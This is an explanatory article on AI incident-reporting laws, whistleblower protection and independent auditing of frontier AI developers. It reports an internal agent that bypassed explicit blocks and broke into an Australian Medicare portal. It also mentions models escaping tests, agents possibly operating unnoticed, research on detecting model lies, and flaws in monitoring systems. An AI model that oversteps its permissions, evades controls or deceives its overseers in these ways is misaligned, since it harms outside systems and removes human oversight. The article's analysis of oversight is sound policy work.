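An incident report can be very short. According to IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher, a report in New York must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The contents are much the same in California and Illinois. A regulator would have to ask further questions to learn the cause.

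### An agent in a Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test in which an agent had to research public spending on medicine. The agent was for internal use and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. Early on 19 June, Canberra time, it then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts that the government later tabled in parliament.

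OpenAI says it found no evidence of access to patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported in September that the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that ministers called the impact relatively minor. But the agent had bypassed explicit blocks and created a small test file on the server.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

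The following table assumes that the agent used a model large enough for these laws to cover and that OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August. The entries for New York and Illinois show what would have applied had their laws already been in force.

| | Reportable? | Deadline if it were | A report on 10 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Probably not | 27 August | 14 days late |
| New York | Probably not | 15 August | 26 days late |
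| Illinois | Probably not | 15 August | 26 days late |
| EU | Doubtful | 17 August | 24 days late |

The breach meets none of the four tests in the three states. Nobody stole model weights, nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The agent evaded an Australian website's controls, but there is no public evidence that it deceived OpenAI.

The EU's definition of a serious incident doesn't fit well either, because the breach caused no serious harm to health or property. The table instead uses the code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. Lawyers could dispute whether this breach was serious and whether the Act's exemption for research and testing covers an internal agent.

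Developers could also dispute when the reporting period starts. In California it starts when the developer discovers the incident, so OpenAI could argue that it had discovered only a suspicious entry by 12 August and needed until September to confirm it. Illinois leaves less room for this argument, because the 72 hours start when the developer learns enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Accounts of New York's law from December 2025 differ. According to CIO Dive's report on the governor's announcement, the period starts when the developer learns of the incident. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, quote a version in which it starts when the developer determines that one has occurred. A company that spent a month confirming the facts would be late under the first wording but on time under the second.

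Under all four laws, the reporting deadline starts running only when the developer notices a problem. The breach went unnoticed for about eight weeks, and a developer that monitored its agents less closely could have taken longer to notice it without missing a deadline.

None of these laws would have required OpenAI to tell Australia either. The state laws don't limit reports to domestic incidents, but the reports go to state officials. Officials in California and Illinois may pass them to their legislature, their governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the laws don't list foreign governments as recipients.

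A report also has to reach someone who will read it. OpenAI emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia opened the message for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Australia's government is investigating why its systems failed to detect the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

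### If an employee had wanted to speak up

Suppose an OpenAI engineer had read the security team's note in August and thought Australia should know. SB 53 would protect her only if her job included assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

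She would also need reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk posed a substantial danger to the public or that the company had broken the act. A breach that exposed only statistics probably meets neither condition. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not to a foreign government or a newspaper. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report illegal conduct.

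SB 53 gives the employees it covers a fairly strong position in court. Once an employee shows that speaking up contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. If she wins, she can also recover her legal fees. Illinois's act lacks both rules, although it protects reports to the state's emergency management agency. Both laws require an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates, though Davis Wright Tremaine credits Illinois with going further than California on this point.

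New York's act has no whistleblower provisions. Since August 2026, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors and workers in any role.

### SB 53's first year

Public documents produced under SB 53 are hard to compare. According to an analysis prepared for the California State Assembly when SB 53 was still a bill, it prescribed no particular standards for disclosures. One company can measure how often its model helps with a dangerous task, while another asks a panel of experts for an opinion, and both can summarise the result in their own words. Europe's platform audits are also hard to compare.

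Checking the documents is harder still. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI laws, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI also quotes Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the law, as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

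The public record doesn't show how many incident reports California has received. The law exempts the reports from public records requests, and the state doesn't have to start publishing yearly summaries until 2027. Legislators and the governor may see individual reports, possibly with redactions, according to CalMatters (2025). Even they can't tell from a small number of reports whether little went wrong or companies interpreted the definition of an incident narrowly.

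A study for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, reviewed the law in November 2026. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, call SB 53 a critical first step that lets companies design their own safety practices while the state builds up the means to check them. They treat some basic matters as still open, such as how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. They also say California will need to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. (One of the writers now works for the office that receives the reports and another for the AI developer Anthropic, so some of them have a stake in how the law works.)

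The state seems to agree that the reporting duty is too narrow. Eight days later, Newsom released recommendations, not yet law, to expand the duty, have the state set baseline safety standards and let officials order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) cites, as one reason, dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. Under SB 53, developers must report an escape that injures nobody only if it meets the deception test.

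### What silence costs in Illinois

The fines may be too small to persuade a developer to report if it weighs the cost of reporting against the expected penalty, as the chemical company did with its leak.

Suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer $2 million in legal fees and a lost contract. Illinois can fine the developer at most $1 million for a first violation, so failing to report is cheaper even if the violation is certain to be discovered. The maximum fine for later violations is $3 million, so reporting is cheaper only if the chance of discovery is above two-thirds. At a 20% chance, the expected fine is at most $200,000 for a first violation and $600,000 for a later one.

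The smallest company that counts as a large developer has revenue of about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine for a first violation is less than one day's revenue. In the EU, a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million. With the same 20% chance of being fined, its expected fine would be €60 million.

Illinois might be able to treat one cover-up as several violations, because a missed report, a false public statement and a breach of the company's own framework are each punishable by a fine. These fines apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents in both Illinois and California, but they face no fine under either state's act if they fail to do so.

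This calculation leaves out some of the reasons companies have to report incidents. If a journalist exposes a cover-up, the lost customers may cost the company far more than any of these fines. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach although none of the four laws clearly required it to, at a time when it was already under close scrutiny for earlier incidents.

### Reporting in confidence and publishing later

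California's legislators justified keeping incident reports secret on the grounds that disclosure could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. The Medicare case supports their argument. In its email, OpenAI explained that anyone could make the server carry out instructions through its public interface, without a password. If OpenAI had published this on 10 September, hackers could have tried the method before Services Australia had opened the email.

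That is a good reason to delay publication, but a weaker one once someone has fixed the flaw. Security researchers commonly report a flaw privately to the software's maker and publish the details after a set period, often 90 days. Lawmakers could treat incident reports the same way, with an extension if the danger continues.

California and Illinois set no date after which individual reports become public. The yearly summaries are a poor substitute. So few companies train models of this size that useful details may reveal which company a summary describes, and omitting them may leave other developers with very little to learn. In Illinois, the public could wait two years for a summary of an incident in January 2027.

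A fixed date would also limit delays that have little to do with security. Australia's prime minister announced the Medicare breach two weeks after OpenAI's email, and government staff worried in the tabled messages that the company would disclose it publicly before the government was ready.

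## Auditing a frontier AI developer

A developer's safety framework, model reports and incident reports contain what the developer chose to put in them. An auditor would check them against evidence from inside the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe in detail how this could work. Their auditor verifies what a company claims about safety and security, and also judges its systems and practices against outside standards. (Several of the writers work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have an interest in demand for such work.)

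Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that edits customers' software, and its website promises that the agent almost never deletes files without permission.

### From a promise to a testable claim

The auditor can't test "almost never", so she asks for a number, and the company commits to fewer than one task in 100. She then needs to define a failure. The company might argue that deleting a temporary file doesn't count, or deleting a file that the customer can restore from a backup. Brundage and colleagues recommend settling these questions before anyone sees the results. Otherwise the company could see three deletions in the results and find a reason to exclude each one.

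For broader questions, such as whether the company manages risk well, an auditor can draw on laws, international standards, industry practice and the company's own policies. But Brundage and colleagues concede that nobody has yet written generally accepted criteria in enough detail.

The auditor also has to decide which systems to examine. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor's correct findings about one part of a company don't hold for the whole. She might test the public agent and miss an internal version with wider permissions. (The OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal was an internal one without the usual safeguards.) The company might connect the agent to a new tool after she has finished. A model that behaves well in a chat window may do harm once other software lets it take hundreds of actions in a row. A company can also protect its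 public service well but leave its model weights exposed to thieves, who could then run the model without safeguards.

They therefore want auditors to look at the whole company, including its computing hardware and how its staff make decisions, and to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft and tampering, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. California's and New York's laws leave out that last category. An audit of the deletion claim alone can be much narrower, as long as the report makes that clear.

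### What the auditor needs to see

With black-box access, an auditor can send a model inputs and read its outputs, much as a customer does. With white-box access, she can inspect everything inside the model, including its weights and the values it computes between input and output. Grey-box access falls between the two. Black-box access is nearly enough to check the deletion claim, but she also needs records of what customers ask the agent to do and evidence that customers get the same version she is testing.

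Documents alone may not help an auditor much. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks a million documents are no more useful to an auditor than none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Staff can point out which documents matter and where practice departs from policy.

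Because companies worry about leaks, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could read the most sensitive material on a company's premises or on devices it issues, much as prospective buyers examine a company's secrets under strict controls. Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them could train a model to pass. Auditors can include distinctive text in the questions and check later whether a new model has learned it. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should count the refusal against it.

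### How much access is enough

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured what auditors gain from extra access. They trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied each network's size, the number of queries it could use and its access to the internals of the model it audited.

One task was to measure how differently a model treats two groups of people. The researchers built 1,650 small models with known gaps between the groups. More queries and larger auditing networks improved the estimates considerably, while access to the models' internals helped only slightly. This is unsurprising because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which an auditor can see without that access.

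Access mattered much more for catching a dishonest developer, one that sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored each auditing network by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Networks that saw only the model's final yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.5 however many queries they had. Full access to the model's internals raised the average to roughly 0.69.

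The researchers also tried to detect lies by four large language models. They used an existing collection of conversations, in some of which the instructions told the model to lie. An auditing network trained on 3,000 conversations, without access to a model's inner layers, scored 0.90 on average. With access to one inner layer, it scored 0.92 after training on only 100 conversations and 0.98 after training on 3,000. Access to more layers improved the score very little.

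These detectors did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. With the most data and access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and the detectors for two of the models did no better than guessing on one kind of lie. More training conversations often made this worse, perhaps because the detectors had learned quirks of the original lies. An auditor who relied on the 0.99 score could greatly overestimate how well the detectors would work on other kinds of lie.

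Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and computing power together, based on the question the audit is meant to answer. If a company won't reveal its model's internals, it could let an auditor who is testing for fairness make more queries instead. But extra queries would be a poor substitute if the auditor suspects the company of swapping the answers. The evidence is limited, since two of the three tasks used tiny models and the researchers always knew the right answers, which a real auditor doesn't.

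### Three hundred trials without a failure

To test the deletion claim, the auditor draws 300 tasks at random from last month's customer use and runs the agent on copies of the files. In all 300 trials, the agent deletes nothing without permission. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so she can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. This limit is the oven auditor's factor of 3 divided by 300. A single unauthorized deletion would have raised the limit to about 1.6%, so the company could not have claimed a pass, even though the best estimate of the rate would be only 0.3%.

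A rate of 1% may be far too high for a popular product. Suppose customers give the agent a million tasks a day, and each trial costs $2 in computing.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Cost of the trials | Deletions a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $600 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $6,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | $600,000 | 10 |

A computer can easily detect a missing file, but if a person needed five minutes to judge each result, 300,000 trials would take 25,000 hours. For rare but disastrous failures, an auditor will usually need evidence besides trials, such as proof that the agent has no permission to access the backups.

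The 1% limit also holds only if the trials resemble real use. Suppose a tenth of customers' tasks give the agent an administrator's powers, and the auditor leaves them out because they are hard to copy. Her 300 trials put no limit on failures in those tasks, so the overall rate could exceed 10%. Random tasks also reveal little about misuse, because an attacker can try thousands of requests and needs only one that works. Auditors test safeguards against misuse by having experts try to break them, which is called red-teaming. If the experts fail, that is some evidence that the safeguards work, but auditors cannot calculate a failure rate from it.

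The result applies only to the version she tested. A new model, a new tool or a looser filter could change the failure rate. She can repeat the 300 trials every week for $600 each time, but few companies would pay for 300,000. The limit also fails to hold if the model behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use, a problem researchers have not solved.

### A conclusion that expires

The auditor might conclude with 95% confidence that version 4.2 of the agent, as customers used it in October, deleted files without permission in fewer than 1% of tasks. Her report should explain how she reached that conclusion, what she left out and why, and any reservations she has. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors in the draft, but would keep a record of its objections so that it can't quietly negotiate the findings.

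A conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. Auditors should therefore list the assumptions behind each conclusion, which should lapse when any of them stops being true. Auditors could examine slow-changing matters, such as the chain of command, once or twice a year, and review new models and serious incidents as they arise. Automated monitoring would cover settings that change daily.

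It is difficult to decide which changes to an agent should require a new audit. Most updates fall somewhere between correcting a spelling mistake in the agent's instructions, which shouldn't require one, and giving it an administrator's powers, which should. The industry has not agreed on a threshold.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers also need to know how thoroughly the auditor investigated. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ most in how much the auditor has to trust the company.

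| Level | Duration | Access | Deception it could withstand | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions; selected documents; some interviews | Very little, since the auditor takes most statements at face value | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access; internal safety documents, sample logs and decision records; staff from several departments | Selective use of good results, but not a sustained cover-up | $1 million or more |
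| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | Most concealment, but not tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything in AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs throughout and short-notice inspections | A determined, well-funded effort to cheat, unless the method is entirely new | Several million dollars a year |

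At AAL-1, the auditor runs her own tests and looks for glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents. Some professions wouldn't call this an audit. At AAL-2, she also repeats a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the model she examined is the one customers use.

At AAL-3, the auditor needs to know whether the company has shown her everything. One method is to account for its computing power. A company with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the projects it has disclosed used 6 million, she would ask about the other 1.2 million. The chips may have been idle, or the company may have trained a model it didn't disclose. This accounting is technically hard to do well, and at the lower levels she would mostly have to rely on what the company tells her.

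At AAL-4, auditors would assume that the company will cheat if it can. Several separate teams would inspect the company, and engineers would take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues think a safety agreement between the United States and China might need this much checking.

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers whose models are within about a year of the best, and recommend that the leading developers reach AAL-2 soon. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought both might be possible in 2027, but only with large investments.

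### What Illinois will require from 2028

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law goes further than California's and New York's by requiring independent audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move away from relying solely on documents that developers write about themselves. Large developers must have an audit every year from 1 January 2028 or from 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later.

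The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the act, which sets out duties on frameworks, model reports and internal-risk summaries that Illinois largely copied from California. The section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report incidents is in section 15, so an auditor could complete the required audit without checking whether the company reported every incident on time. The auditor would at least see the company's procedures for identifying and responding to incidents, because the framework must describe them.

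The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors access to all "materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of whatever the company published. The company may require auditors to read the materials on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. Those restrictions could make it hard for auditors to keep working papers that another expert could check. The act doesn't mention interviews with staff or the right to run tests on a model, so an auditor may have to argue for both.

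Her report must state whether the company has "substantially complied". It must describe and explain any material deviations and recommend better ways to ensure compliance. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for them have real authority. The report must describe the methods used and the information she reviewed, name the people involved and disclose conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it.

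The act doesn't define a material deviation. The oven maker's auditor could start from 5% of profit as a threshold, but there is no similar rule for judging a company that released a model two days before finishing a test it had promised. The act sets no assurance level either. It calls for "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which could mean a few weeks' work at one company and several months' at another.

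### Following a plan and having a good one

A company can follow its framework and still be unsafe. For example, a company might promise in its framework to ask 20 engineers, before each release, whether the new model could do their jobs. An auditor can confirm that the company asked all 20 and recorded their answers, but Illinois mostly doesn't require the auditor to judge whether 20 opinions are enough to justify a release.

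In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its Claude Opus 4.6 model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic had carried out and reported a survey could have missed most of these problems.

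The Illinois auditor may be able to examine such questions indirectly. If a company publicly calls a risk very low based on a poor survey, she could ask whether the statement is misleading. But the act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which will protect many statements that rest on weak arguments.

To judge whether a plan is adequate, someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Brundage and colleagues mention proposals for governments to set a maximum level of risk in certain areas and let private bodies work out how to stay below it. Until a government sets that level, compliance with a plan is easier to audit than the plan's adequacy. Auditing compliance is still useful against a company that skips its own tests to release a model before a rival.

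### The comparison with financial audit

The oven maker's auditor works from established criteria. Accounting standards determine when a sale counts as revenue, and thousands of companies apply them in much the same way. An AI developer mostly sets its own criteria in its framework. A group of AI evaluators has published a standard called AEF-1, but it covers matters such as evaluators' independence and the disclosure of limits on their access, and can't be used to determine whether a model is safe enough to release.

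An AI developer holds nearly all the evidence about its own training runs and tests, whereas the oven maker's customers and bank can confirm its figures. Outsiders do have some records of an AI developer's work. If the developer rents chips, for example, the chip owner's invoices could show how much computing power it used, and customers may have their own logs of what an agent did. But no outsider can confirm why the company decided to release a model.

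A set of accounts also doesn't change during an audit. The oven maker's 2026 sales are the same when the auditor examines them in March 2027 as they were on 31 December, but an AI developer may replace its model while the auditor is writing her report.

Financial auditors also have some evidence on error rates, from studies of company records and PCAOB inspections. Nobody has comparable figures for AI audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring how often different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. That would be a start, although two auditors can agree because they both miss the same problem.

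The consequences of a bad audit are also weaker. A listed company generally needs an unqualified opinion to satisfy the SEC, but in Illinois a developer can release a model after a damning audit. If the audit shows that the company broke its own framework, the attorney general could seek a fine of at most $1 million for a first violation. Brundage and colleagues hope for outside pressure, such as from insurers that offer better terms for audited models and governments that refuse to buy unaudited ones.

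Enron and Wirecard passed financial audits that had most of these advantages. Auditors of AI developers lack them, so in this respect the comparison with financial audits makes AI audits look better than they are.

### What outside reviewers saw in 2026

Several companies gave outside reviewers access before any law required it. METR (2026) read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and published a review of it in March. Brundage and colleagues had counted an earlier METR review of this kind among the first AAL-1 audits.

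METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and some confidential information. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that such agents could plausibly have begun operating on a small scale without people's knowledge. The review period ended four months before the Hugging Face attack, so the review couldn't cover models the companies built in between.

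From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each placed a researcher inside OpenAI to study how the company monitors its agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and question some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several flaws. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. They assessed the system as it stood on 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it. The review had some of the access of an AAL-2 audit and the length of a short AAL-1 audit.

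Neither these reviews nor the Hugging Face investigation covered a whole company. Still, in three weeks, the two researchers who studied OpenAI's monitoring found flaws that the company had apparently missed, which suggests that even modest access is useful.

OpenAI has since signed agreements with four assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, and ask whether existing safeguards would detect it. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. As ITPro describes the agreements, none of the four is assigned to check how well OpenAI guards its model weights or whether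 managers overrule the safety staff.

### Whether to start now

The best argument for waiting is that a bad audit can be worse than none. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very hard to ensure that test results mean much outside the tested setting. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems grow more complex. An auditor who can't measure what people care about will tend to check the paperwork instead, and her signature may reassure the public as the certificate in Karachi did.

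Qualified auditors are also scarce. Krywko reports that Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team. If the law creates demand for audits faster than people can learn to do them, weak firms will take the work. Britain's first compulsory company audits, in 1844, did little good, partly because nobody ensured that the auditors were competent.

The best argument for starting audits now is that many useful checks need no new science. An auditor can already find out whether a company ran the tests it promised, who approved a release and whether anyone ignored a warning. METR found the miscounted survey answer by checking the company's evidence. People are also unlikely to develop good standards without practice, and the alternative for now is to take each developer's word. Brundage and colleagues point out that other industries often waited for a disaster.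 The United States began requiring approval of new drugs only after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. Even a $600,000 audit would cost the smallest company covered by the Illinois act about 0.12% of its yearly revenue, so the price is not a serious obstacle.

The case for waiting is convincing for certificates that a model is safe, but much less so for checks on a company's records and promises, provided the auditor lists what she could not test. Companies could use 2027, before the Illinois audits begin, to find out how reliable such checks are by having two teams audit the same developer independently and then compare what each missed.

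## Who may audit AI developers, who pays and who publishes

Illinois requires audits of AI developers from 2028. California has passed laws on who may sell AI audits, a bill is before Congress, and the largest developers have made promises of their own. Under the state laws and the promises, the developer picks the auditor, so it can still look for a lenient one, as factories in Gujarat once did.

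| | California, AB 1405 and SB 813 | Illinois, SB 315 | Pledges to host evaluators | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor | The developer, from a state register | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Who pays | The developer | The developer | Still under negotiation | The developer |
| Who licenses or re-checks the auditor | A state agency registers auditors and investigates complaints | No licensing scheme | Nobody | Nobody |
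| Who controls publication | The auditor reports to the developer | The developer publishes, with redactions | Not settled | No published rule |
| What follows a bad finding | It may count in a lawsuit | A possible fine, if the developer broke the act | The developer decides | A committee of the developer's board reviews it |

### California registers the auditors

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813. AB 1405 controls who may sell audits, but neither law requires a developer to have one. From 1 January 2029, according to Mondaq, nobody in California may offer or carry out a "covered" audit without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Checking whether a developer follows its safety framework, as SB 53 requires it to, would probably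 count. A research group that only measures how often a model makes mistakes might not need to register.

Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, three years longer than American rules require for the audit of a listed company. They may not take a client if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they may not evaluate their own earlier work. They may not assign anyone who, within the past twelve months, was materially responsible at the client for the subject of the audit. An engineer who ran a developer's safety tests until March 2029 could not audit those tests until March 2030, and would probably have to wait longer if she still owned shares in the company.

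The rule on auditors going to work for developers is weaker. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with a client for twelve months after the audit. The final law only stops them from seeking or accepting one while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and ask the developer for a job days later. Financial auditors in the United States face a stricter rule: a firm can't audit a listed company whose finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year.

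Anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the rules, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This spares accountants a second set of independence rules, but the board may know little about AI models. The register relies heavily on complaints, as New York City's hiring law did, but the developer's own staff are best placed to notice a shallow audit, and they may welcome it.

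Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up their implementation. Mondaq's account is inconsistent about the deadline for opening the register, giving both 1 May and 1 December 2027. The ban on unregistered auditors still starts in 2029.

### What a state credential is worth in court

SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of auditors, called independent verification organisations. To qualify, an organisation must show the agency that it can assess an AI system's risks and identify suitable ways to measure them. The law gave the agency until 1 January 2028 to set up the scheme (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026), and the executive order brought the deadline for publishing the criteria forward to 1 May 2027. Each qualifying organisation must later send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and any funding that could affect its independence.

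Developers have a reason to hire a verifier because an audit may help them in court. If someone sues over harm that a model caused, the fact that the developer was audited under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq, the phrase is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

An earlier version of SB 813 would have helped developers much more than the final law. If a state-approved body had certified the model at the time of the injury, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise. If an AI agent wiped a hospital's appointment records, for example, the hospital would have had to rebut that presumption to win. Under the final law, the court can weigh the audit with the other evidence, and the hospital can argue that the auditor never tested the agent on medical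 records or that the developer ignored the auditor's advice.

The change was good because without it, developers would have had a strong reason to look for the verifier that certified models most easily. They still have some reason to do so.

Verifiers may be able to reuse earlier audits. The agency must design its requirements so that, once an earlier audit has been checked for omissions, companies don't pay twice for much the same work. Reusing an audit saves money, but a mistake in it could carry over into the new one unless someone repeats the test.

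Newsom's order also asked the agency to advise, by 16 November, on placing verifiers inside the developers' offices and having them check safety frameworks and risk assessments. The recommendations he has since released are not yet law.

### Illinois, Virginia and Congress

Illinois requires an audit by an auditor independent of the developer, who must disclose any conflicts of interest in the report. Disclosure helps readers, who might learn, for example, that the audit firm earns ten times as much from advising the developer as from auditing it. But they can't tell from the disclosure how much the advisory work influenced the findings, and by then the audit is over. California's rules would exclude some such firms beforehand, but the state's register covers audits of compliance with California law, so it may not apply to an auditor who checks only the Illinois duties.

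Virginia may add its own rules. The state's HB 797 required a legislative commission to recommend a system for licensing AI auditors, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, which advises legislators on AI bills. Virginia legislators could consider a bill in early 2027.

Congress could replace this patchwork with a national rule. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill from Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, would require the largest AI companies to undergo independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI endorsed parts of the bill on 15 September, the first time it had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. The bill would also place outside evaluators inside the developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda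 Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

In late November the FRONTIER Act was still a proposal. If it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. Broadband Breakfast lists several questions for the next Congress, including who will license the auditors, who will pay them, and whether developers must fix a model that fails.

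Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. An evaluator who arrives after a release will have the same difficulty as the auditor reading the council officer's note from November.

### Evaluators with a desk at the company

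An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for a long period instead of visiting once a year. In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting such evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Microsoft has suggested a similar idea, according to Broadband Breakfast.

An evaluator who works in an AI company's offices can learn that managers are rushing a release before the model is out. She can ask an engineer what a confusing document means, and she may notice that nobody invited the safety team to a meeting. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had only six days at OpenAI's offices.

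People who work beside a company's staff every day may start to see things the staff's way. American bank regulators have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision, and he found its staff too deferential to the banks. The regulator paid those examiners, and they had legal powers. An evaluator who works inside an AI developer by invitation has a weaker position, since the company can decline to renew the arrangement. Rotating evaluators every couple of years would help, but they would leave just as they had learned how the company works.

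Evaluators can also depend on a developer for computing, even if they take no fee from it. California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports on SB 813 alongside the roughly $400,000 in computing credit that OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators. An evaluator relying on such credit who needs another $50,000 of it to investigate a suspicion about the developer has to ask that developer for it.

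### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) agreed to safety commitments. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the agreement as a continuation of self-regulation. The Czech news site iDNES.cz lists four commitments in *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026): strong internal controls to monitor what models can do, internal teams to run those controls, outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams.

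The companies met government officials on 3 December and set deadlines. According to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies are to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December. They are also to announce by then how they will introduce controls that, among other things, stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. They committed to setting minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The commitment on the board committee is looser, since each company "will aim to" have it meet by that January date to review compliance.

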